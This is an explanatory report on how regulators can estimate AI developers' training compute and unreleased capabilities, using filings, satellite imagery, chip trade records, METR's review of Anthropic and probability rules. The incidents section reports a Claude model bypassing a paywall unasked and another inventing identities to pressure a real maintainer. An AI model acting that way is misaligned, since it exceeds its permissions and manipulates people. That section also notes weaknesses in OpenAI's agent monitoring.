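
### What company filings show

MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings disclosed how much they had spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. They converted each model's training compute into chip-hours, assuming chips like Nvidia's H800 at 15–35% utilisation for most of the training, and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00. Because a company pays for training before it releases a model,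 they matched each year's spending with the models released up to a quarter later.

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest of the money on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. Only some of this counts towards the EU's legal total.

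An assessor can also use a developer's spending to calculate an upper bound on its training compute. At $2 an hour, Z.ai's $216 million would have paid for 108 million chip-hours, which at 25% utilisation would have performed about 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Across the range of Denain and Wu's assumptions, the result varies from 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But they estimate that Z.ai spent only about $27 million on final training runs, so the bound would be about eight times too high even for all its released models combined.

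The shares are uncertain for several reasons. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, and Denain and Wu estimate that training one of those, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million. Their article gives utilisation during reinforcement learning as 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another, and the choice of range could change the estimated cost of that stage several times over. Z.ai's figure excludes spending on hardware the company owns. The shares also measure spending, and chips tend to be less busy during research than during final training runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

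Regulators can also check a company's claims against its spending. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. A company that claims to own a 100 MW site should therefore have spent, borrowed or raised about $3.8 billion. Spending on this scale may be hard to hide, even for a secret project. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest that intelligence agencies look for purchases of chips, raw materials and other data-centre components. They think this could be ready in less than a year.

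### Thinner records in China

In the United States, an assessor can often compare satellite images with detailed permits. In China, fewer documents are available, and a building often covers the substation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows that an outsider can still learn a lot. Builders began clearing land for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. By August 2026, three were running, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Signs that they were running included parked cars outside, water vapour above the cooling towers, and coloured smears on the fans. The smears appear when the fans are spinning, because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment.

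Epoch AI based its forecast for the next building on a local government announcement that the builder had completed a filing in September, and assumed that installing servers would take three more months. For another building, due in 2028, it multiplied a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger area. An error in either report would carry over into the forecast.

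The other uncertainty is the type of chip. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger and makes its own, so it is reasonable to assume they are Ascend chips. If the buildings held the same mix of chips as Colossus 2, 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the estimate. At a Chinese site with a different owner, an assessor would have to consider whether that owner could have obtained restricted American chips.

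### Trade records and smuggled chips

Since 2022, American companies have needed a licence to export their most powerful AI chips, and the US government has refused licences for China by default. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that China still gets restricted chips through illicit channels, opaque networks of sellers and gaps in the rules, including resale by companies in other countries. Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of smuggling cases, from which an assessor can learn names, quantities and prices.

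Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Because some smuggling goes undetected, it estimates with 90% confidence that the true total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. The two estimates cover different periods and use different units, so they do not contradict each other.

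Customs records can help regulators detect smuggling even when no one is caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In one smuggling case described by CNAS, servers with 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 64,000 H100s, nearly enough to fill the 100 MW site in the example. But customs figures can also differ because countries value goods differently or record different countries of origin, and not every server contains AI chips.

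Government procurement notices can reveal computers that public bodies intend to buy. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* mentions a tool that searches Ukraine's public procurement website to estimate the country's computing capacity. Neither procurement notices nor other announced plans prove that the computers were delivered. In 2025 Quartz reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts, although the US government had not granted the licences they needed to buy them.

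Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, contradicted him. Nvidia has a commercial interest in denying smuggling, so the indictments and news investigations that Epoch AI collected are better evidence than Huang's statement.

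Chinese companies can also rent American chips from cloud companies instead of importing them. *How Much US Compute Is China Renting from the Cloud?*, an analysis reposted online, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end is about the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this computing power unless cloud companies are required to identify their customers. Until that is required, an upper bound on a Chinese developer's computing power that counts only chips in China may be far too low.

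### Whether a developer could hide a large site

Most published work on hidden data centres concerns possible treaties to limit AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) think that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that sites with more than 100,000 are hard to hide. They are unsure about sites with 1,000.

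*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains why large data centres are easier to spot than small ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site would stand out. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container.

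The number of places to check grows in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A team of analysts could examine every known site above 10 MW, though the list of those sites is probably incomplete, especially for China. Electricity records could help narrow the longer list of sites above 0.1 MW, because data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories.

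The 10 MW limit comes from a single image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its test and missed all four below it. Nobody had tried to hide those sites. A data centre with concealed cooling equipment would be harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten also count chips to estimate an upper limit on the size of a hidden site. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in its data to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million. Small errors in the data can greatly change that remainder. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and added about a million to the "Other" category.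 The error was only 5% of the world total but as large as the entire remainder.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates with 80% confidence that a well-run Chinese effort could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the United States had unambiguous evidence. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes this estimate, which assumes that the effort starts a year before a US–Chinese agreement and that the United States carries out its side competently. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group expects the two governments to locate about 98.5% of existing chips under such an agreement, partly from the customer records of Nvidia and other suppliers. A regulator acting alone, without the agreement or the records, should expect to miss more. The group says it remains very uncertain about covert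 projects.

Teague and colleagues also examined whether a data centre could be hidden on the seabed, though they consider an underground site or a disguised factory more likely. Cold water would cool the chips, and a cable from shore could supply 150 to 200 MW, but repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and many repairs need someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. A government willing to pay for a very large amount of spare hardware might still manage it. Teague and colleagues think satellites would be unlikely to detect the heat from a site in deep or rough water, but could watch the shipyards that build the pressure vessels. Cable-laying ships also broadcast their positions, and perhaps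 only 20 to 30 in the world can lay the power cables such a site needs.

All these odds are for sites far larger than a developer would need to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In Epoch AI's data, 0.1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about 20,000 chips, which could perform 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A 5.2 MW site could reach the threshold in the same time, but it would be only half the size at which the image classifier began to work.

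## Judging models that have not been released

A developer's chips and electricity limit what it could have trained, but they do not show what its newest model can do. Until the developer releases that model, an assessor has to rely on what the developer and its staff disclose, and on the trend in the models it has already released.

### Results that others can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. A mathematician can check a proof without access to the model, so a correct proof is good evidence of ability even though it comes from the developer.

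Regulators cannot calculate a success rate from a list of successes unless the company also discloses how many problems the model tried. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) puts that number at about 4,000, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. The rate could be very different for other problems, and regulators cannot infer from it how good the model is at cyberattacks.

Software maintainers can check reported security flaws in the same way. Axios reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the company opened a site that credits its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 flaws. The total covers several models, so it does not show how many GLM-5.3 found.

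A company's summary of its own internal evidence is much harder to check. In August 2026, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, so readers of the public version would have thought the company was further from it than its private figures suggested.

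METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) judged that the previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and wording of a staff survey.

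### Incidents, investors and staff

Companies sometimes disclose what a model did during internal work. Anthropic confirmed that during an internal statistics project, Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the US state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists this case alongside a UK institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer.

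One such incident proves that a model can do something outside a benchmark. The number of disclosed incidents is a poor guide to how often the behavior occurs, because a company can disclose only the incidents it notices. METR and the research group Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents in July, so OpenAI may have missed some incidents.

Statements to investors are useful because a company can face lawsuits if it misleads them. In a filing before its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as quoted in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.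 An assessor can take this as evidence that the company expects much stronger models soon, but not as a measurement of any particular model.

Revenue is an even less direct sign. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since its revenue has been growing tenfold a year. If two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows by a factor of 3.5 every year and the other by 10, their combined revenue grows by a factor of 6.75 in the first year and 8.3 in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

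Staff can describe how they use an unreleased model, but their accounts usually concern their own work. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if code quality had not changed, coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

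Cotra, who also works at METR, explains why a large increase in researchers' speed can produce a much smaller increase in the pace of model progress. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If people and chips matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of researchers' speed, so tripling its pace requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. By the same formula, Kwa's doubling would make algorithmic progress only about 1.4 (√2) times as fast.

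Leaks can reveal that a model exists. Leaked information about Claude Mythos Preview indicated that it belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. An assessor could have used this to predict a jump in capability, but not its size.

### Extrapolating from released models

An assessor can also start from the trend in released models. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has been rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose a company's staff begin using each model three months before its release, and internal progress is steady. On the day of a release, the newest internal model is three months ahead of the public one:

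14 / 12 × 3 = 3.5 points.

The lead then grows until the next release. If that comes two months later, the internal model will by then be five months, or 5.8 points, ahead.

The estimate depends equally on the rate of progress and the interval before release. The table shows the lead on release day under different assumptions. The last column gives the internal model's expected score on a test on which the public model scores 50%, calculated from the slope Epoch AI estimated for the puzzle test ARC-AGI.

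| Points gained per year | Months before release | Internal model's lead | Its score, if the public model scores 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 3.5 points | 68% |
| 14 | 6 | 7 points | 81% |
| 28 | 3 | 7 points | 81% |
| 28 | 6 | 14 points | 95% |

If internal progress speeds up, outsiders will not see it immediately. Suppose a company's best internal model has 160 points on January 1, and progress then doubles from 14 to 28 points a year. Until April, the company releases only models that its staff were already using before the change, so the public trend does not change. On April 1 the best public model has 160 points. An assessor who adds the usual 3.5 points, for three months of progress at the old rate, would estimate that the best internal model has 163.5 points, when it actually has 167.

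By July 1 the best public model has 167 points, 3.5 more than the old trend predicts. The assessor could still easily mistake the difference for noise, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K2.6 was almost 11 points wide. The internal model has meanwhile reached 174.

Outsiders can detect an acceleration in AI capabilities once they have enough data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. But this method needs results from models released after the change, so it is least reliable for the most recent months.

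METR later published a chart that gives a rough check on the three-month assumption. It shows scores for Anthropic's public and internal models on AECI, the company's own version of the index. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, used the chart to calculate the gap between public and internal models for each day from late February to late September 2026, and found an average of about 5 points. That is about four months of progress at 14 points a year, or about two months at the recent rate of 27–29 points a year given in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026).

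### What METR learned inside Anthropic

The chart comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. They dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, which put internal and public models on the same timeline.

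Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The table gives the figures that Bot Mutiny reports.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
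| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty, which matter more. Brinsa notes that most of the other methods fitted the data about equally well.

The internal data changed the estimated speed only slightly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7, well inside METR's interval. The data helped more in choosing between explanations. Claude Mythos Preview was far above the old trend, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was close to it, so from public models alone an outsider could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace of progress had otherwise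 stayed the same. The newer internal models made that explanation much less likely.

dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the chart well. An assessor who extrapolated from that fit would expect future models to improve more slowly than METR's main estimate implies.

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. An outsider would have found this very hard to establish from buildings and chip sales. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was much less sure of this figure, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

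### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. Readers can examine the chart of index scores, but Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are missing.

Anthropic's threshold requires both a doubling of progress and a plausible link to AI. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A regulator could reach the same conclusion, but only by trusting METR on the link to AI. Public estimates of progress range from well below a doubling to well above it.

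Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for keeping compute and training details from the public while offering METR "employee-like access". The reason is plausible, since competitors would benefit from knowing what makes research faster. But it could justify withholding almost everything a regulator would need to check the conclusion.

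There are good reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models, and it had already criticized two of Anthropic's risk reports. But Anthropic granted access voluntarily. It could refuse individual requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems.

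A regulator with the power to demand documents could use the redacted report to decide what to request. The report has a table of evidence that METR saw but could not describe, including possible bottlenecks, forecasts for a future model and estimates of algorithmic progress. A regulator without that power could ask the company to let a second evaluator read the full version and publish its own conclusion.

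A regulator could also ask for hands-on testing. For an earlier report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' reasoning. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. Such testing would show what a model can do now, while the records METR studied at Anthropic show how quickly its models are improving.

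### Delayed and restricted releases

Companies also delay releases or limit them to some customers, which leaves most assessors without access for a time. While Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

The hold put CAISI at little disadvantage. CAISI published its results 34 days after Z.ai announced the model but only 20 days after the weights were due, close to the 22 days it had needed for GLM-5.2. Nobody else could download the model during the hold either. If CAISI had been one of Z.ai's partners and had spent those two weeks testing, it might have published its assessment about six days after the release instead of 20.

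Some American restrictions have no end date. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before they can use the models best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A registered assessor cannot test anonymously, and a company can refuse to register a foreign agency. CAISI has tested American models with some safeguards switched off, but an agency in another country may get only the public versions.

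This can distort an agency's estimate of how far behind other models are. Suppose a restricted American model scores 5 points higher than the best one the agency can test. The agency would underestimate a Chinese model's lag by about four months if the leaders gain 14 points a year, or two months if they gain 28. The Chinese developer may also have a better model that it has not released, so the agency should describe its result as a comparison of available models, not of the two countries' developers.

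The restrictions that Beijing has reportedly discussed would hinder outside assessors far more. If China allowed its best models to run only on services for domestic customers, foreign agencies could no longer count parameters, remove refusals or keep test questions private. They would have to test through a partner with lawful access in China, or through a reseller that might be serving a different model. If China banned public release altogether, they could rely only on published results, leaks, company filings and extrapolation.

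Extrapolation would also become less reliable every month. If the last released model had 155 points, an assessor who assumed progress of 14 points a year would expect 169 a year later, while one who assumed 28 would expect 183. An agency could partly make up for this by training the last released model further and treating the improved score as a rough minimum for what the developer could have achieved. Such an experiment with GLM-5.2 might have given an early warning of GLM-5.3's jump in cyberattack ability.

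## Combining the evidence into a finding

An assessor who has tried several methods will usually have answers that disagree. In an invented example, an assessor wants to know whether a closed model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Errors in compute estimates multiply, so it is easier to work with the logarithm, on which the threshold is 25 and each whole unit is a factor of ten. One method gives 25.3 (2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP) with a standard error of 0.4, and another gives 24.9 (7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP) with a standard error of 0.3.

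The assessor should first check that the two estimates are compatible. They differ by 0.4, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so chance could easily explain the gap. If the second method had given 23.9, the gap would be almost three standard errors. The assessor should then look for a mistake instead of averaging the estimates, because neither method would support the average of 24.4.

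Compatible estimates can be averaged, with each weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The weights here are 6.25 and 11.1, or 36% and 64% of the total:

0.36 × 25.3 + 0.64 × 24.9 = 25.04, with a standard error of 1 / √(6.25 + 11.1) = 0.24.

The combined estimate is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95% interval from 3.7 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²⁵. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the model exceeds the threshold is about 57%.

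Published estimates often come with an interval instead of a standard error. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, so Epoch AI's three confidence levels, with intervals of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 each way, correspond to standard errors of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 orders of magnitude. An estimate at the lowest confidence level therefore gets a ninth of the weight of one at the highest. Epoch AI bases the level on the most uncertain of a model's compute, parameter and data figures, so the error in the compute figure alone may be smaller.

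### Assumptions that the methods share

This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. They would not be if each method multiplied its estimate of training tokens by the same disputed count of active parameters. The methods would then differ only in how they estimate the tokens, one from the size of the data set and the other from a reported training speed. If the parameter count has a standard error of 0.25 (a factor of 1.8), averaging the two results cannot reduce that part of the error.

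The assessor should combine the independent parts first and add the shared part once:

1. Without the shared error, the standard errors are √(0.4² − 0.25²) = 0.31 and √(0.3² − 0.25²) = 0.17.
2. Weighting by these gives 24.99, with a standard error of 0.15.
3. Adding the shared error back gives √(0.15² + 0.25²) = 0.29.

The interval now runs from 2.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the chance of exceeding the threshold falls to 48%. The two methods together are hardly more precise than the second one alone. A real case could be worse. The early estimate of Kimi K3's active parameters was less than half the true number, so two methods that relied on it could have agreed closely while both were too low by a factor of two.

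Evidence can also be circular. An assessor who estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores cannot then cite that estimate as separate evidence that the model is capable. For the same reason, Epoch AI warns users to leave out compute estimates based on benchmark scores when studying how compute relates to scores.

The estimate also has to include all the compute that counts toward the legal threshold. If both methods covered only pre-training, adding 20% for post-training and private synthetic data would raise the chance of exceeding the threshold from 48% to 59%.

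### Adding upper and lower bounds

A bound only rules values out, so the assessor cannot average it with the estimates. Suppose the developer had about 10 MW of computers for 90 days, enough for at most 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate gives a 48% chance of exceeding the threshold, including a 14% chance of exceeding this upper bound. Removing that 14% leaves 34% out of 86%, so the chance of exceeding the threshold falls to about 40%.

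Regulators can also combine lower bounds on parameters and training tokens into a lower bound on compute. If a test of memorized text shows that a dense model has at least 100 billion parameters, and the developer trained it on at least 10 trillion tokens, its training compute was at least 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, the same test would give a minimum only for total parameters, not for the parameters used on each token, so it would give no minimum for compute.

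| Evidence | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Chance above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Two methods, treated as independent | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 57% |
| Two methods with a shared parameter count | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 48% |
| The same, with the upper bound | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 40% |
| The same, with the lower bound instead | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 63% |

An upper bound of 10²⁶ FLOP would change almost nothing, because the estimate already makes values above it very unlikely. But if the assessor mistook that bound for a third estimate with a standard error of 0.3, the average would rise to 3 × 10²⁵ and the chance of exceeding the threshold would rise to 99%. Bounds can also be wrong, for example if the developer rented a second site that nobody found. An assessor who doubts a bound should publish the result with and without it.

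### Three rules for a doubtful case

The simplest rule is to act whenever the best estimate is above the threshold. This rule is easy to explain, but it is wrong almost half the time when the estimate is near the threshold. In the example, correcting for the shared parameter count would reverse the decision.

A second rule is to act only above a chosen probability. If the regulator can compare the cost of a wrong accusation with the cost of missing a model, it should act when the probability exceeds

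cost of a wrong accusation / (cost of a wrong accusation + cost of a missed model).

If a wrong accusation would do four times as much harm as a missed violation, the regulator should wait until it is 80% sure that a violation occurred, but 20% is enough if the harms are reversed.

A wrong accusation can do serious harm, especially to a small company. The EU can fine any company with a turnover below €500 million up to €15 million. That maximum would be more than a tenth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which was $105 million according to CAISI. A regulator that loses such a case in court will also find the next one harder to bring. If the regulator instead misses a model that the law covers, the developer may skip the required risk assessments and safeguards. That mistake does the most harm before an open-weight release, because nobody can reverse the release.

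The chosen probability also affects whether developers benefit from secrecy, because secrecy makes outside estimates less precise. The table shows how high the best estimate must be before the regulator acts.

| Probability required | Standard error 0.3 | Standard error 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 50% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 80% | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
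| 95% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |

If the regulator requires 95% confidence before it acts, a secretive developer can train a model almost ten times larger than an open developer can before the regulator steps in. If it requires only 20%, secrecy works against the developer, but the regulator will wrongly accuse many companies. At 50%, which is the same as acting on the best estimate, secrecy neither helps nor hurts the developer on average.

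Under the third rule, the regulator uses the estimate only to decide whether to demand information. A mistaken request uses up some of the developer's staff time and legal fees, so the regulator can set a low probability threshold, such as 10% or 20%, without doing much harm. A developer can avoid the request by publishing its figures with evidence. Mätzler reports that the EU's AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, which could provide further evidence.

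A good request asks for the most useful fact first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes advice from INESIA, the French evaluation institute, to ask first which results would change the next step. In the example, the most useful fact is the number of active parameters. The chance of exceeding the threshold rises to 87% if the true count is 50% higher than the assessor assumed, and falls to 10% if it is a third lower.

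The third rule is the best of the three for a regulator that can punish silence, as the European Commission can. EU law also gives developers a reason to notify the Commission, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes, because a provider that does so can contest the classification at once. CAISI has no such power over a company in Beijing. It can only publish its estimate, list the questions the developer did not answer, and base its advice to American users on the probability.

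### What a published finding should contain

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells them to record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the test code and every setting, and to keep full logs. It does not cover how to interpret the results. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute also asks evaluators to share limitations, uncertainty and conflicts of interest.

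| Part of the finding | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Subject | Exact files or API name, host, numerical precision and test dates |
| Method | Settings, scaffold, budget, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on |
| Result | Best estimate, interval, and each assumption that could reverse the conclusion |
| Developer's figures | Its own claims beside the assessor's, and its reply |
| Withheld material | What kind of material, why, and who has seen it |
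| Review | A date, and the events that would bring it forward |

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good example of most of this. For each topic, CAISI gives its overall judgement, its results and the claims of the developer, Z.ai, and notes where Z.ai published nothing, as on cyberattack. But the assessment is dated July 8, 2026 and gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so someone must have edited it after July 8. A list of changes would show readers whether anything else is different.

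An assessor can overstate a model's performance if it uses the same questions to choose a prompt and to measure the final score. If 20 prompts were equally good and the true score were 50%, the highest-scoring one would get about 59% on 100 questions by luck. The network therefore recommends separate questions for tuning and for the final score.

Some material has to stay private. The Canadian institute lists dangerous technical content, working methods for getting past safeguards, and test questions that developers could train on. It favours openness by default, and suggests that assessors publish how they built a test containing such material, perhaps with harmless sample questions, and share the details with trusted governments or the developer. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which reflects the views of AI companies, instead restricts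 access until there is high confidence that widening it is safe. That is reasonable for a laboratory protocol but too strict for a score or an interval, which would help an attacker very little.

Too much secrecy also makes a finding less credible. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that secret White House evaluations allow people to suspect that companies won approval through political connections. An assessor can reduce this suspicion by letting a second agency read the withheld material and state publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

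The regulator should also publish its own choices, such as when it stopped testing. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) proposes a public list of such decisions for AI companies, because they affect a safety claim as much as the technical results do. The same is true of a regulator's claim. The review date should be early. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after it released GLM-5.2, so a yearly review would have been too slow.

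### Wording the confidence

American intelligence agencies learned the danger of vague wording from their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The National Intelligence University lists it among the estimates that expressed confidence in terms they didn't explain. Congress ordered reforms in 2004, and the agencies now follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them.

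The middle three of the directive's seven levels of likelihood are "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%) and "likely" (55–80%). On this scale, the invented model is "likely" to exceed the threshold if the two methods are independent, but has a "roughly even chance" if they use the same parameter count. With the upper bound added, the model is "unlikely" to do so.

The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. It forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence, so a finding on the invented model could read: "There is a roughly even chance (48%) that training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. We have low confidence in this judgement because both methods rely on one disputed parameter count." The directive also requires analysts to consider other explanations, identify evidence that would change their view, and explain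 any change from earlier judgements.

A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief objects that nobody can judge human behaviour to within five percentage points, and that analysts seldom use the official scale. An assessor can address much of this criticism by giving a number beside each probability word and using round figures where the evidence is weak. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release but gave no number, so readers cannot tell whether it meant 60% or 90%.

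### When the assessor has an interest in the result

A government that tests its rivals' models may gain from a poor result. CAISI, for example, promised in February 2026 to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that experts and policymakers privately fear that the United States is not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. The speakers were anonymous, so the article shows that the fear exists but is little help in judging whether it is justified.

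CAISI's record is more impartial than its mandate might suggest. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI found the Chinese model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. An agency that only wanted to promote American products could have omitted that result.

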